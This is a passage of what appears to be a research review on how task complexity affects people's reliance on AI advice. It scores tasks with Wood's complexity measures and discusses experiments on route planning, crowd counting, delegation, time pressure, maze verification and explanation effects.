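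A few separate counts would serve readers better than the present scores. An experiment with thirty simple loan decisions, each with an AI recommendation and highlighted features, would score 8 for component, 30 for coordinative and 0 for dynamic complexity. A fuller description would list six cues in the file, two more from the AI, three dependencies within each case, thirty independent cases and no changes during a decision. This fits in one sentence and lets readers apply whichever definition of complexity they prefer.

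In the doctoral thesis *Living in the Age of AI*, Salimzadeh (2024) kept the rules essentially unchanged and repeated an earlier plan for a tool to score tasks automatically. Such a tool could remove disagreements between scorers, but if it used the same rules, its scores would still conflate the number of cases with their dependence on one another.

### Scales published since 2025

Newer work hasn't converged on one scale. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* measures complexity only by the number of variables, with levels at four, eight and twelve. It points out that these levels suit simple tasks such as planning a route, but that medical data can have hundreds of variables, so such datasets would all fall in the top level. Only one of the studies it tabulates reported how complex its task was, so little seems to have changed since 2022.

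*A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) sorts tasks into three levels of complexity without using counts. Low-complexity tasks are routine and have clear goals, moderate ones require judgement based on several factors, and high-complexity ones combine ambiguity with interdependent factors. A manager could sort tasks quickly this way, but an experimenter would struggle to, because a task with many interdependent factors and no ambiguity, such as a chess problem, doesn't clearly belong to any level. Both this framework and *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode* treat risk separately from complexity. The latter also has separate criteria for uncertainty and for how much the way of doing a task varies.

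*Automated Generation of Complexity-Validated Decision Scenarios Using Large Language Models* has the most detailed scoring. Its Wood component gives half a point per act for up to ten acts and one point for each cue per act, up to five. Coordinative complexity adds 1, 3 or 5 points for low, moderate or networked dependence among acts, and dynamic complexity adds 0, 2 or 4. The maximum score is therefore 5 + 5 + 5 + 4 = 19. The caps prevent the enormous scores that Salimzadeh and colleagues got from combinations of features, but they also hide real differences, because doubling the number of cues doesn't change the score of a task that already has five per act.

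Here is how each method would score the thirty simple loan decisions if officers made both assessments and then read an AI recommendation without an explanation.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Salimzadeh and colleagues | component 7, coordinative 30, dynamic 0 |
| Figliè and colleagues | component 7, coordinative 3, total 13 |
| Number of variables | 6, between low and medium |
| Three levels without counts | probably moderate |
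| Automated scoring, Wood component only | 6.75 out of 19, if dependence among the acts is moderate |

Some experimenters measure complexity with participants' ratings instead of counts. In *The Influence of Prior Discourse on Conversational Agent-Driven Decision-Making* (2025), people used a chatbot for simple and complex versions of three tasks, including allocating a budget and choosing an investment, and then filled in the NASA workload questionnaire. Participants rated the complex versions as more mentally demanding, with effect sizes of about 0.6 to 1.2. But other researchers can't tell from the ratings which feature of the task to change to produce the same difference elsewhere.

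### What experimenters change to make a task more complex

Experimenters have made tasks more complex in at least six ways. The table shows each applied to the simple loan decision, which has a component complexity of 6 and a coordinative complexity of 2 by Wood's method. None of the six ways affects dynamic complexity.

| What changes | Example | Component | Coordinative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | the officer must also consider rent and number of children when assessing ability to repay | 8 | 2 |
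| Constraints | the property must also be worth more than the loan | 8 | 3 |
| Options | the officer picks the safest of five applicants | 6 or 26 | 2 or 10 |
| Calculation steps | debt is in dollars and income in euros, so the officer must convert one using an exchange rate | 7 | 3 |
| Reasoning depth | the income an applicant needs depends on how good their credit history is | 6 | 3 |
| Degraded images | the scan of the applicant's payslip is blurred | 6 | 2 |

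The simplest way to manipulate complexity is to add features, but the effect depends on which features are added. Rent and number of children are new cues if the officer needs them, while redundant or irrelevant features lengthen the file without raising component complexity in Wood's account. Useful features also reduce uncertainty, so an experimenter who goes from four features to twelve should report how many of the eight added features help predict the outcome.

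A constraint usually needs its own cues and its own check, which the final decision then depends on. In the table, the new check uses the property's value and the size of the loan as cues. Trip-planning experiments such as the one in Salimzadeh's thesis vary constraints, as does *Better together?*, the experiment on assigning students to rooms. But a strict constraint can make a task easier. For example, a traveller who must arrive by noon has no trains to compare if only one arrives by then.

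Options are the hardest to score. An officer choosing among five applicants makes the same two assessments for each. If repeated acts and facts of the same kind count only once, both scores stay the same. If each applicant's facts count as separate cues, there are 5 × 5 = 25 cues about applicants plus the policy limit, and the final choice depends on ten assessments. Wood's rule that only distinct acts count supports the lower scores, but these omit the work of comparing applicants, which Campbell's multiple paths capture better.

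Calculation steps and reasoning depth both add complexity mainly by making one act depend on another. The currency conversion adds an act that the officer must complete before assessing ability to repay. Greater reasoning depth can add a dependency without changing the file. In the table's example, the officer sees the same six cues, but she can't judge whether the applicant's income is sufficient until she has assessed the credit history. An experiment that varies only reasoning depth therefore isolates coordinative complexity better than one that adds features or constraints.

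Blurring an image changes none of Wood's three kinds of complexity, as long as people can still make out the information without extra steps. The officer needs the same figures from a blurred payslip and uses them in the same way, but she can be less sure that she has read them correctly. Blurring therefore mainly affects uncertainty and difficulty.

Blurring an image and lengthening a file can affect reliance on AI for different reasons. If the AI received a sharp copy of the payslip and the officer only a blurred one, its recommendation contains information she doesn't have, so she has good reason to follow it more often, even if complexity has no effect on her. If both can read a longer file in full, she doesn't have that reason, although the AI may still be better at combining the figures. Researchers who group blurred images with longer files under "complex tasks" could mistake a sensible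 response to poor information for a response to complexity.

To vary dynamic complexity, an experimenter would have to change the task while someone is doing it. Much real work with AI advice changes in this way, including monitoring patients and directing traffic, but most of the tasks that Salimzadeh and colleagues scored stay the same from start to finish.

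## Do people follow AI advice more when tasks get harder?

In most experiments, people follow advice more on harder tasks, at least by some measures. This can be reasonable, because when a task gets harder for the person but not for the adviser, the adviser's answer is more often the better one.

### When following more advice is right

Suppose a loan officer working alone correctly decides 90 of 100 simple applications and 60 of 100 complex ones. An AI system correctly decides 80 of 100 in both groups. Every decision is yes or no, and the officer's mistakes are unrelated to the AI's.

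| | 100 simple files | 100 complex files |
|---|---|---|
| Officer and AI disagree | 26 | 44 |
| AI is right in those cases | 8 | 32 |
| Officer is right in those cases | 18 | 12 |
| Best rule when they disagree | keep her own answer | switch to the AI's |
| Correct final decisions under that rule | 90 | 80 |
| Wrong recommendations followed, out of 20 | 2 | 20 |

These rules are best if the officer can't tell from a file whether she or the AI is right. If she always switches to the AI's answer on the complex files, she makes 80 correct decisions, 20 more than she would alone.

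She can't tell good advice from bad on either the simple or the complex files, and only her own accuracy differs between them. By the usual measures, though, she seems to go badly wrong on the complex files. She follows all 20 wrong recommendations, her relative self-reliance falls from 1 to 0, and her relative AI reliance rises from 0 to 1. By Guo and colleagues' definition, she doesn't over-rely on the AI, because a rational decision-maker with the same information would follow it just as often.

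The rate at which people follow wrong advice also doesn't show how much harm it does them. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) simulated software agents, not people, deciding when to defer to an AI. Over-reliance rose from about 0.02 on the easiest tasks to 0.38 on the hardest. On hard tasks, the agents over-relied more on a low-quality AI (0.280) than on a high-quality one (0.119), but their reliance errors did less harm with the low-quality AI (0.167 against 0.441), partly because they would also have done badly alone. These figures depend on the rules the researchers gave the agents, so they illustrate the difference between how often errors happen and how much harm they do, but they are not evidence of how people behave.

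People can also follow advice too little when a task is hard for them. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), people followed an AI's recommendations 4.5 percentage points less often because they were concerned about their image. They knew the AI was right 85% of the time, but the answers they gave instead seem to have been right only about 25% of the time. An experimenter who measured only over-reliance would have counted the drop as an improvement.

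### The trip-planning experiment

Salimzadeh, He and Gadiraju (2024) tested complexity most directly, in *Dealing with Uncertainty*. They asked 258 people to choose routes for three trips, minimizing both travel time and cost. For each trip, participants chose a route, saw an AI's recommendation with an explanation in pictures and text, and chose again. Each correct answer earned them a £0.20 bonus. The researchers set the AI to be right on two of the three trips.

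Participants had to consider four, eight or twelve features of the trip, such as traffic and weather. Half the conditions gave exact values for a trip starting immediately. The others involved a trip two weeks away and gave ranges, estimates or probabilities, such as a low chance of rain. Each person was in only one of the six conditions. Adding features raised component complexity, but the researchers designed them so that no feature's meaning depended on another's.

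| Average | 4 features | 8 features | 12 features | Exact information | Approximate information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Switch fraction | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Accuracy | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy with disagreement | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| Relative AI reliance | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.38 |
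| Relative self-reliance | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

All the differences are statistically significant except two: agreement by number of features (p = 0.8) and relative self-reliance by type of information (p = 0.1).

People followed the AI more on complex trips by one measure but not by another. The switch fraction nearly doubled between four and twelve features, but people's final choices matched the AI's no more often. With approximate information, people switched more, but their final choices matched the AI's less often.

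The two measures diverge because people disagreed with the AI more often to begin with. Assuming that people who already agreed with the AI kept their answer, the measures are related roughly as follows:

final agreement = initial agreement + (1 − initial agreement) × switch fraction

Putting the averages into this formula gives an initial agreement of about 54% with four features, 38% with eight and 32% with twelve. The estimates are rough, because the published switch fractions are averages over people who had different numbers of disagreements. But they fit the researchers' observation that people on complex and uncertain trips often began by disagreeing with the AI. *When in Doubt!* (Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2024) also found more disagreement when pairs of people decided together.

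### Did people rely too much on complex trips?

Salimzadeh and colleagues interpret their results as under-reliance on the simpler trips and over-reliance on the more complex ones, and Figliè and colleagues cite the experiment as one of four that link harder tasks to stronger over-reliance. The accuracy figures suggest a different reading. Someone who accepted every recommendation would have been right 67% of the time. People with four features scored 79%, so their own judgement helped. People with eight or twelve features scored 58% and 61%, so they would have done better by always following the AI.

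On the complex trips, then, people switched to the AI's answers more often, which was an improvement, but they still followed the AI too rarely overall. They could hardly have known this, since three trips are too few to learn how good an adviser is.

Part of the fall in relative self-reliance, from 0.64 to 0.38, may come from mistakes people made before seeing any advice, which would make it weaker evidence of harm than it appears. Each person saw only one wrong recommendation, so their score could only be 0 or 1, and it is undefined for anyone whose first choice on that trip was already wrong. The averages suggest that these people may have been given a 0. Otherwise, the score of 0.64 with four features would mean that people gave up a right answer for a wrong one 36% of the time, which would be odd because they switched in only 18% of all disagreements.

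Accuracy and agreement provide a check that avoids this problem. On the two trips where the AI was right, agreeing with it and being right are the same thing. Any gap between the two measures must come from the trip where it was wrong:

3 × (accuracy − agreement) = share of people who got that trip right − share who chose the AI's wrong route

The result is about 0.51 with four features, 0.12 with eight and 0.18 with twelve. People's final answers on the trip with wrong advice were worse when there were more features to consider. The published averages can't show how many of them the AI misled and how many would have been wrong without it.

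The number of features was also tied to uncertainty. Half of the features depended on the time of travel, as traffic does, when there were four, and more than half did when there were eight or twelve. The presentation of these time-dependent features changed more than that of the others when the trip was two weeks away. A person planning a future trip with twelve features therefore had more information to process than a person with four, and more of it was uncertain.

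This overlap can't explain everything, because accuracy with disagreement also fell as the number of features rose for people with exact information. For people with approximate information, it fell between four and eight features but recovered at twelve, where it was higher than for people with exact information. Salimzadeh and colleagues suggest that people facing so much complexity and uncertainty gave up some control and relied on the AI, which raised their accuracy close to the AI's.

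The recovery may not be reliable, though. Each of the six conditions had about 43 of the 258 participants and used its own set of trip scenarios, so one unusually easy trip or one obviously wrong recommendation could have shifted a condition's average.

People's trust in the AI did not change detectably with complexity or uncertainty. Salimzadeh and colleagues measured trust with a questionnaire after the last trip, adjusting for people's numeracy, familiarity with such systems and general inclination to trust them. They favour the explanation that people switched more often, without trusting the AI more, because they were less confident in their own answers, but they do not list self-confidence among their measures.

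Checking the advice may also have seemed like more effort than it was worth. People tended to make their final choice within about twenty seconds of seeing the recommendation, without going back over the information or exploring other routes. But people with approximate information clicked the route controls more than those with exact information, so they had not simply stopped trying.

### Is the effect specific to AI?

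People might follow any adviser more when they are struggling. In three online experiments published in 2021, a total of 1,500 participants estimated how many people were in ten photographs, five easy and five hard, with crowds of 15 to 5,000 people. After their first guess, they saw a number that the researchers attributed either to an algorithm trained on 5,000 images or to the average guess of 5,000 other people. Then they guessed again.

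Because the answers were numbers, people could move part of the way towards the advice. The experiments measured this as a weight on advice:

weight on advice = |final guess − first guess| ÷ |advice − first guess|

Someone who first guesses 100, sees advice of 200 and settles on 150 has a weight of 0.5.

In one experiment with 530 people, the weight people gave to advice was 0.15 higher on hard photographs than on easy ones, or 0.08 higher after adjusting for factors such as confidence and accuracy. Across the three experiments, the algorithm's advantage over the crowd grew by only 0.036 to 0.038 on hard photographs. Most of the effect of difficulty therefore came from people being more willing to take advice from either source. The algorithm's additional gain is also less certain, because earlier experiments had found that difficulty made no difference to people's preference for algorithms,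 or even reduced it.

In two of the three experiments, the "algorithm" always gave the true number, so any move towards the advice improved the guess and over-reliance was impossible. In the other experiment, half the advice was twice the true number. People gave accurate advice more weight than inaccurate advice, but the difference seems to have shrunk on hard photographs. That is plausible, because people can count 15 heads and reject an estimate of 30, but they can't easily tell a crowd of 5,000 from one of 10,000.

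A larger crowd doesn't make the task more complex by Wood's indexes, because it only requires repeating the same act. These experiments therefore show that people take more advice when a task is more difficult, whether or not it is more complex in Wood's sense.

### Handing over the whole prediction

People can also rely on an AI by letting it do the task. In *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration*, Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju (2024) asked 611 people to play a farmer and predict how much water two invented crops would need, given the hours of sunshine, the temperature and the wind speed. The easier crop's needs depended almost entirely on wind, and participants got a hint to focus on wind and ignore temperature. The harder crop's needs depended on all three, and participants had to work out the relationship from examples.

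After 20 worked examples and 10 practice rounds, participants made 10 predictions for each crop. Each time, they chose whether to keep their own prediction or delegate to the AI without seeing its prediction. They could earn up to 35 coins, losing one for each unit of error.

For about a third of participants, the simulated AI used the correct formula for both crops, so its only errors came from random variation. Half of these participants faced small errors in every round, and the other half faced large but rare ones.

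| | Easier crop | Harder crop |
|---|---|---|
| Small, constant random errors: average human error | 7.8 | 12.0 |
| Average AI error | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Predictions delegated | 46% | 78% |
| Large, rare random errors: average human error | 9.1 | 13.8 |
| Average AI error | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| Predictions delegated | 52% | 71% |

People delegated the harder predictions to the AI far more often. They were right to, because with small random errors, keeping a prediction cost about 5 coins on average for the easier crop and nearly 10 for the harder one. But almost everyone should have delegated every prediction for both crops, so people relied on the AI too little even for the harder crop.

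Unlike the trip-planning study, this experiment measured participants' confidence. About 25% had no confidence in their own predictions for the harder crop, compared with 5% for the easier one. This is consistent with the idea that people turn to AI because they doubt themselves, and with Parkes's finding that how difficult a task feels predicts reliance.

However, confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. When the AI was at its best, people predicted the harder crop more accurately with small, constant random errors than with large, rare ones, but they were less confident in those predictions. Erlei and colleagues suggest that constant small errors made it harder for people to feel they had found a useful rule. These less confident people may also have delegated more, but the difference was significant only after adjusting for numeracy and attitudes to risk.

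Other groups had an AI that made large systematic errors on one crop. For the easier crop, people reacted sensibly. Those who could beat the flawed AI delegated only 10% to 20% of their predictions to it, while those who couldn't still delegated around 55%. For the harder crop, people delegated less regardless of how good their own predictions were. They could see that the AI had become worse, but without a useful rule of their own, they seemed unable to judge whether it still outperformed them.

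The AI's mistakes on one crop also affected how much people relied on it for the other. When it did badly on the harder crop, people delegated the easier one less, even though its predictions for the easier crop were as good as before. Delegation of the easier crop fell from 46% to 35% with small random errors and from 52% to 41% with large ones. Mistakes on the easier crop raised delegation of the harder one from 71% to 82% with large random errors, but made no significant difference with small ones.

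When an experiment gives the same people simple and complex cases, they may follow the AI less on the simple ones after seeing it make obvious mistakes on the complex ones. The measured effect of complexity would then include that spillover. The trip-planning experiment avoided this problem by giving each person only one level of complexity.

The delegation results don't isolate the effect of complexity either. The harder crop came without a hint and required one more useful number than the easier one, which is a small increase in complexity in Wood's terms. The missing hint probably mattered more than the extra number, but only an experiment that varied the two separately could show this.

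### Harder because of a time limit

A deadline can also make a task harder. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) found that people judging whether two faces matched relied more on automatic face recognition when they were under time pressure. Earlier research that the paper discusses suggests why this could be reasonable. People were right about 60% of the time when they saw faces for 0.2 seconds, compared with nearly 90% when they had two seconds. If a program's accuracy stays the same, its advice becomes much more useful relative to the person's own judgment as the time shrinks.

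*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a pathology experiment in which the average weight that 28 participants gave to AI advice rose from 0.48 without time pressure to 0.54 with it (p = 0.017). The increase is modest, and judging whether 0.54 was too high or still too low would require knowing how far the participants' own accuracy fell.

When people rely more on AI advice under pressure, they also don't necessarily use it better or worse. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) had people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine. They created pressure with a bonus for right answers, a deduction for wrong ones, or a bonus for right answers within a time limit. Pressure improved appropriate reliance under some conditions and reduced it under others.

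A study must vary both the adviser's accuracy and the deadline to show whether people under time pressure still adjust to the quality of the advice. Van Rossum (2025) varied both in *Under Pressure*, where 74 people judged patterns resembling QR codes. The advice came from either an AI or a human expert and was right 60% or 80% of the time. If time pressure increased reliance equally at both accuracy levels, people who could still beat 60% on their own under the time limit might be relying too much on the weaker advice.

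### How much depends on the measure?

The experiments made tasks harder by adding features, enlarging crowds, withholding a hint or shortening the time. Every experiment that measured how far people gave up their own answers for the adviser's found that they did so more on the harder version. The clearest conflict between measures was in the trip-planning experiment, between switching and agreement.

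In a study of programmers using real AI tools, the results also depended on how they were measured. In *Offloading Score* (2026), 40 people completed coding tasks under a shorter or longer time limit, mostly with help from Claude or ChatGPT. The score estimates how much of the mental effort a person handed to the AI by comparing what they did with a plausible way of doing the same work without it. The language model GPT-5.2 constructed the version without AI.

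The reliance score was significantly higher under the shorter time limit (p = 0.018). The number of interactions with the AI, the time spent using it and self-reported mental workload did not differ significantly, though the difference in the share of code the AI wrote was close to significant (p = 0.072). People under the shorter limit reused the AI's output directly in 25.6% of their interactions, compared with 11.9% under the longer one, and rejected it less often. But the researchers already expected time pressure to increase reliance and set the limits to test whether their score would detect the increase, so the result is better evidence for the score than for the effect of time pressure.

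How each experiment made the task harder matters more for explaining why people follow advice. Only the trip-planning study set out to vary the number of cues, and it also changed the kind of cue. The others mostly changed how well people could do the task alone, by varying what they could see, what they knew or how long they had. Their results fit the simple explanation that people take more advice whenever they doubt their own answers. It is still unclear whether complexity has any effect apart from causing that doubt.

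Raees and Papangelis list task difficulty among the factors that reduce appropriate reliance, and recommend checking whether the same measures give similar results for similar people on different tasks. Such a comparison should also record people's accuracy without advice at each level of complexity, because an increase in switching from 18% to 34% could be excessive for people who are right 80% of the time alone and far too small for people who are right 40% of the time.

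## Can people still catch wrong advice when tasks get harder?

A loan officer who doubts her own judgement can still check an AI's recommendation before following it. But checking takes effort and may miss mistakes. Both problems can get worse as a task becomes more complex, and they have different remedies.

### Checking as a choice with a cost

Many researchers have explained over-reliance as a bias or as misplaced trust. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that it is closer to a choice. People weigh the costs and benefits of engaging with a task against those of just accepting the AI's answer, though they may not be aware of doing so. For someone deciding whether to check a recommendation, a simple version of the comparison is:

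p × d × S > E

- p is the chance that the recommendation is wrong.
- d is the chance that checking a wrong recommendation leads the person to the right answer.
- S is the stake, or what the person loses by following wrong advice.
- E is the effort of checking, in the same units as the stake.

The left side is the expected gain from checking, and the person checks if that gain is greater than the effort. Suppose an AI is wrong on 20% of loan files, an officer loses a €10 bonus for each wrong decision, and she follows every recommendation unless she finds an error in it. The effort column shows how much she would pay to avoid checking.

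| File | Chance of detection | Expected gain | Effort | Does she check? | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.9 | €1.80 | €0.50 | yes | 10% |
| Complex | 0.3 | €0.60 | €2.00 | no | 100% |
| Only the effort is higher | 0.9 | €1.80 | €2.00 | no | 100% |
| Only detection is less likely | 0.3 | €0.60 | €0.50 | yes | 70% |

The last two rows show two ways complexity can increase over-reliance. The officer may stop checking a file if it takes more effort to check, or she may keep checking but miss most of the mistakes if they are harder to find. Raising her bonus to €12 would solve the first problem by increasing her expected gain to €2.16, but it wouldn't help with the second unless extra effort also made her better at finding mistakes.

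Checking can also lead people to reject good advice. If f is the chance that they reject advice that is right, the expected gain from checking becomes p × d × S − (1 − p) × f × S. With f at 0.1, the expected gain on the complex file is €0.60 − €0.80 = −€0.20. The officer would do better not to check that file, even if checking took no effort.

People act on their beliefs about these quantities, which may be wrong. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites work by Papenmeier and colleagues in which people thought a model was less accurate when it made its mistakes on easy tasks than when it made them on difficult ones. Someone who excuses mistakes on hard cases may underestimate p and check too little. People can also misjudge effort. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) reports that they overestimate the benefits of AI on simple tasks, so they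 may accept an answer they could have worked out themselves almost as quickly.

### Mazes that take more effort to check

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account with 731 people in five studies. Participants had to find which of four exits a maze led to. Easy mazes measured 10 by 10 squares, medium ones 25 by 25 and hard ones 50 by 50. The researchers set a simulated AI to suggest the right exit 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people scored alone in pilot studies.

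Some participants saw only the AI's suggestion. Others also saw its route, either highlighted on the maze or written as a list of moves such as "left, up, right". Whenever the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall. The first study compared 170 people who saw only the suggestion with 170 who also saw the highlighted route. The second study added 170 people who saw the written moves. The fourth study gave 114 people hard mazes and paid them 1 cent for each correct answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other.

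The published estimates appear to be in log-odds. Converted to odds ratios, they measure how much higher the odds of following wrong advice were in the first condition of each pair than in the second.

| Comparison | Mazes | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation and highlighted route | easy | 1.2 | 0.2 to 8.8 |
| No explanation and highlighted route | medium | 2.5 | 0.7 to 8.0 |
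| No explanation and highlighted route | hard | 5.7 | 2.4 to 15.8 |
| Written moves and highlighted route | medium | 5.1 | 1.7 to 16.1 |
| Written moves and highlighted route | hard | 5.1 | 2.0 to 13.1 |
| 1-cent bonus and 50-cent bonus | hard | 2.5 | 1.5 to 4.3 |

People without an explanation followed wrong advice more often on medium mazes than on easy ones, as the inequality predicts if bigger mazes take more effort to check. A highlighted route clearly reduced over-reliance on hard mazes. People can follow the line and look for a wall, which is much quicker than searching the whole maze. Written moves did not detectably reduce over-reliance at any level of difficulty. They save less work because people have to trace each move on the maze.

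The evidence that highlighting helps *only* on hard mazes is less clear. The interval for easy mazes is so wide that it includes an effect as large as the one on hard mazes. Vasconcelos and colleagues had predicted no difference on easy mazes and count the result as support, but people may have made too few mistakes there for the study to detect a difference.

The larger mazes took more work to check, and they were probably also harder to solve correctly. The researchers kept an easy maze only if all six of their test solvers got it right, and a medium or hard maze only if at least one got it wrong. People checking the larger mazes may therefore have reached the right answer less often.

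The bonus study is better evidence that people choose whether to check the AI's advice, since a fixed bias wouldn't shrink when people are paid more for accuracy. But money can't be the only reason they check. If the AI is wrong 20% of the time, checking for a 1-cent bonus earns at most a fifth of a cent on average, and the first three studies paid no bonus. Some people still checked, perhaps because they wanted to be right or, as a few reported, because they enjoyed the mazes.

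In the fifth study, 76 people chose between earning 100 credits for working without an explanation and earning less for working with one. They would give up about 17 more credits for a highlighted route on medium mazes than on easy ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted route than for written moves. This is consistent with the idea that people value explanations for the effort they save.

Vasconcelos and colleagues had earlier tested the same idea with questions about Wikipedia text, comparing one paragraph with five. They saw no large effect and stopped early. Many participants reported skimming or searching for key words, so the longer text may have added little effort. That explanation is plausible, and it suggests that a longer file isn't always harder to check. But unless researchers measure effort separately, they can explain any missing effect by saying that the task wasn't hard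 enough.

### Checking that fails

People can also miss a mistake when they are shown the information that reveals it. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a statistical model. The model used either two or eight features of each apartment. Some participants saw only its prediction, while others also saw the weight it gave each feature.

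Salimzadeh and colleagues cite this work as a rare example of research that considers complexity, but its experiments varied how much information about the model people had to take in. Every participant saw the same eight facts about each apartment.

The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, no matter how few bedrooms an apartment had, so it priced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms far too high. In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who could see the model's weights corrected this price less than those who couldn't (p = 0.003). A second experiment, with 750 people and prices a tenth as high, gave the same result. People seemed about as able to catch the mistake whether the model used two features or eight.

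The model helped people make estimates for ordinary apartments, but for a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people without the model made better estimates than people who had it.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights had distracted people from the odd number of bathrooms. Their next two experiments support this:

- In the third, 999 people estimated every price before they saw the model. Showing the weights then made no detectable difference to how well they corrected its mistakes.
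- In the fourth, some of the 800 participants saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people who saw the weights again corrected the price less. With it, the difference was no longer significant.

Another possible explanation was anchoring. In the first two experiments, people had to guess the model's prediction before giving their own estimate. Those who saw the two-feature model's weights guessed its predictions most accurately, so they may have anchored on a figure that was too high. But the difference remained in the fourth experiment, which used only the two-feature model and left out the guessing step, so distraction is the better explanation.

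Showing the weights lowered the chance of detection in the inequality, even though the apartment was no more complex. This partly supports counting explanations as cues. The warning restored detection by directing people where to look, though it may also have made them think the model was more likely to be wrong.

### Learning where an AI fails

People don't have to check every recommendation if they know which kinds of cases an AI gets wrong. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) used an assembly-line game to study how people learn this. A simulated AI called Marvin judged whether each object was defective. Players couldn't work out the answer themselves. They could accept Marvin's judgement, which earned 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 if it was wrong, or press a button that gave the right answer but earned nothing.

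If p is the chance that Marvin is wrong, accepting its advice earns 4 × (1 − p) − 16 × p = 4 − 20p cents on average, so a player should accept only when p is below 20%. Marvin's mistakes followed a rule, such as being wrong about every small circle, and players had to discover the rule from the results.

Scores generally fell as players saw more features of each object. More features allow more possible rules. If every feature has two values, there are 12 possible rules of the "small circle" kind with three features and 60 with six. Only two features matter in such a rule, so Wood's component complexity need not rise when other features are added. But players don't know in advance which two matter, so Campbell's idea of searching among many paths describes their problem better.

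Rules with exceptions were also harder to learn. When Marvin was wrong about only 70% or 85% of the objects that fitted the rule, and right about all others, players still improved with practice. When it was wrong about 85% of those objects and 15% of the rest, the share of players who chose the best action stayed near half. This may be partly because accepting Marvin's advice on objects outside the rule earned only 4 − 20 × 0.15 = 1 cent on average, so even a player who had worked out the pattern gained little from using it.

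Each condition had just 25 players, and the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring quarter to remove people who weren't trying. That may also have removed people who tried but failed to find the rule, in which case the results understate how much extra features hurt.

### Over-reliance at high workload

Zhang, Ketenci Argin and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Effect of Mental Workload and Explanations on Appropriate AI Reliance*, recorded the brain activity of 34 people as they identified objects in noisy images. Participants had six seconds to choose one of four labels, then saw an image classifier's choice and answered again. The classifier was a real model, but the researchers selected images so that it was right about 80% of them. In half the trials, a heatmap showed which parts of the image had most influenced the classifier.

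The researchers used brain recordings from each first answer to classify the decision as low or high mental workload. These classifications matched their labeling of the images as easy or hard 79% of the time.

When workload was low, people relied on the AI appropriately, and together they did better than either alone. When workload was high, people relied on it too much and did worse than the AI alone. Their odds of correct self-reliance, meaning rejecting the AI's advice when it was wrong, were about a tenth of those at low workload (p < 0.001). Their relative AI reliance, meaning following its advice when it was right, didn't change significantly, so they weren't simply accepting everything.

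The size of the drop in self-reliance depends partly on how the study counted. Zhang and colleagues counted a switch from one wrong answer to the AI's different wrong answer as over-reliance, but left out cases where someone kept their own wrong answer. A person who switches to wrong advice 30% of the time, whatever their first answer, would have a self-reliance score of 6.3 ÷ 9.3 = 0.68 if they started out right in nine of ten cases where the AI was wrong. If they started out right in only four of ten, their score would fall to 2.8 ÷ 5.8 = 0.48, even though they switch at the same rate.

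 This effect would cut the odds by about half in the example, so it probably explains only part of a tenfold drop.

Adding noise to an image, like blurring a payslip, affects difficulty and uncertainty more than complexity, so the experiment is mainly relevant to the second route. Everyone had the same six seconds, and people who can't make out an animal have little to check the AI's label against.

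### Why explanations help in some tasks and not in others

The heatmaps had no significant effect on reliance or accuracy at either workload level. Zhang and colleagues point out that a heatmap often highlights a sensible part of the image even when the AI is wrong. It shows which part of the image the AI relied on, but not whether the shape there is a cat or a dog.

Vasconcelos and colleagues would expect explanations to reduce over-reliance when using them takes much less effort than solving the task. The heatmaps took almost no effort to look at and still didn't help, so ease of use alone can't be enough.

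*You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024) reports an even harder test of the account. The researchers asked 200 people to read a short biography and choose the person's profession from five options. A simple text classifier suggested one option, and about half the participants also saw highlighting on the words that had most influenced the suggestion. The researchers chose cases so that the classifier was right about 74% of the time, and studied 14 biographies that it got wrong.

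They measured difficulty by how much people disagreed when they had no AI advice:

difficulty = 1 − (a − 0.2) ÷ 0.8

Here a is the share of people who chose the most popular answer, and 0.2 is the share expected if everyone guessed. If 84% agree, difficulty is 0.2, and if 52% agree, it is 0.6. This measures how ambiguous a biography is, while the effort of reading it stays about the same.

Highlighting reduced agreement with wrong advice on easy biographies, but the benefit faded as difficulty rose (p = 0.039 for the interaction). On mazes, highlighting clearly helped only at the hardest level. The results are compatible because the tasks were hard in different ways. Anyone can see that a line crosses a wall, even in a large maze that takes a long time to solve. An ambiguous biography is quick to read, but a reader can't tell from the highlighted word "patients" whether its subject is a physician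 or a surgeon.

The biography result is not strong, however. When the researchers compared each group with decisions made without AI, they found no significant difference, at any level of difficulty, in how far wrong advice had misled the groups. There were also only 14 biographies, so a few unusual ones could have produced much of the pattern.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) offers a theory that fits both experiments. In this theory, explanations are useful only as far as they let people verify the AI's answer, and most tasks don't allow easy verification whatever the explanation. For example, no list of reasons can prove that an applicant will repay a loan. A maze is unusual because an unbroken route to an exit proves that the exit is right.

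The third maze study made wrong advice extremely easy to spot by colouring the route blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this followed wrong advice. But a real system that could detect its own mistakes could usually avoid giving the wrong advice at all.

### Explanations written by language models

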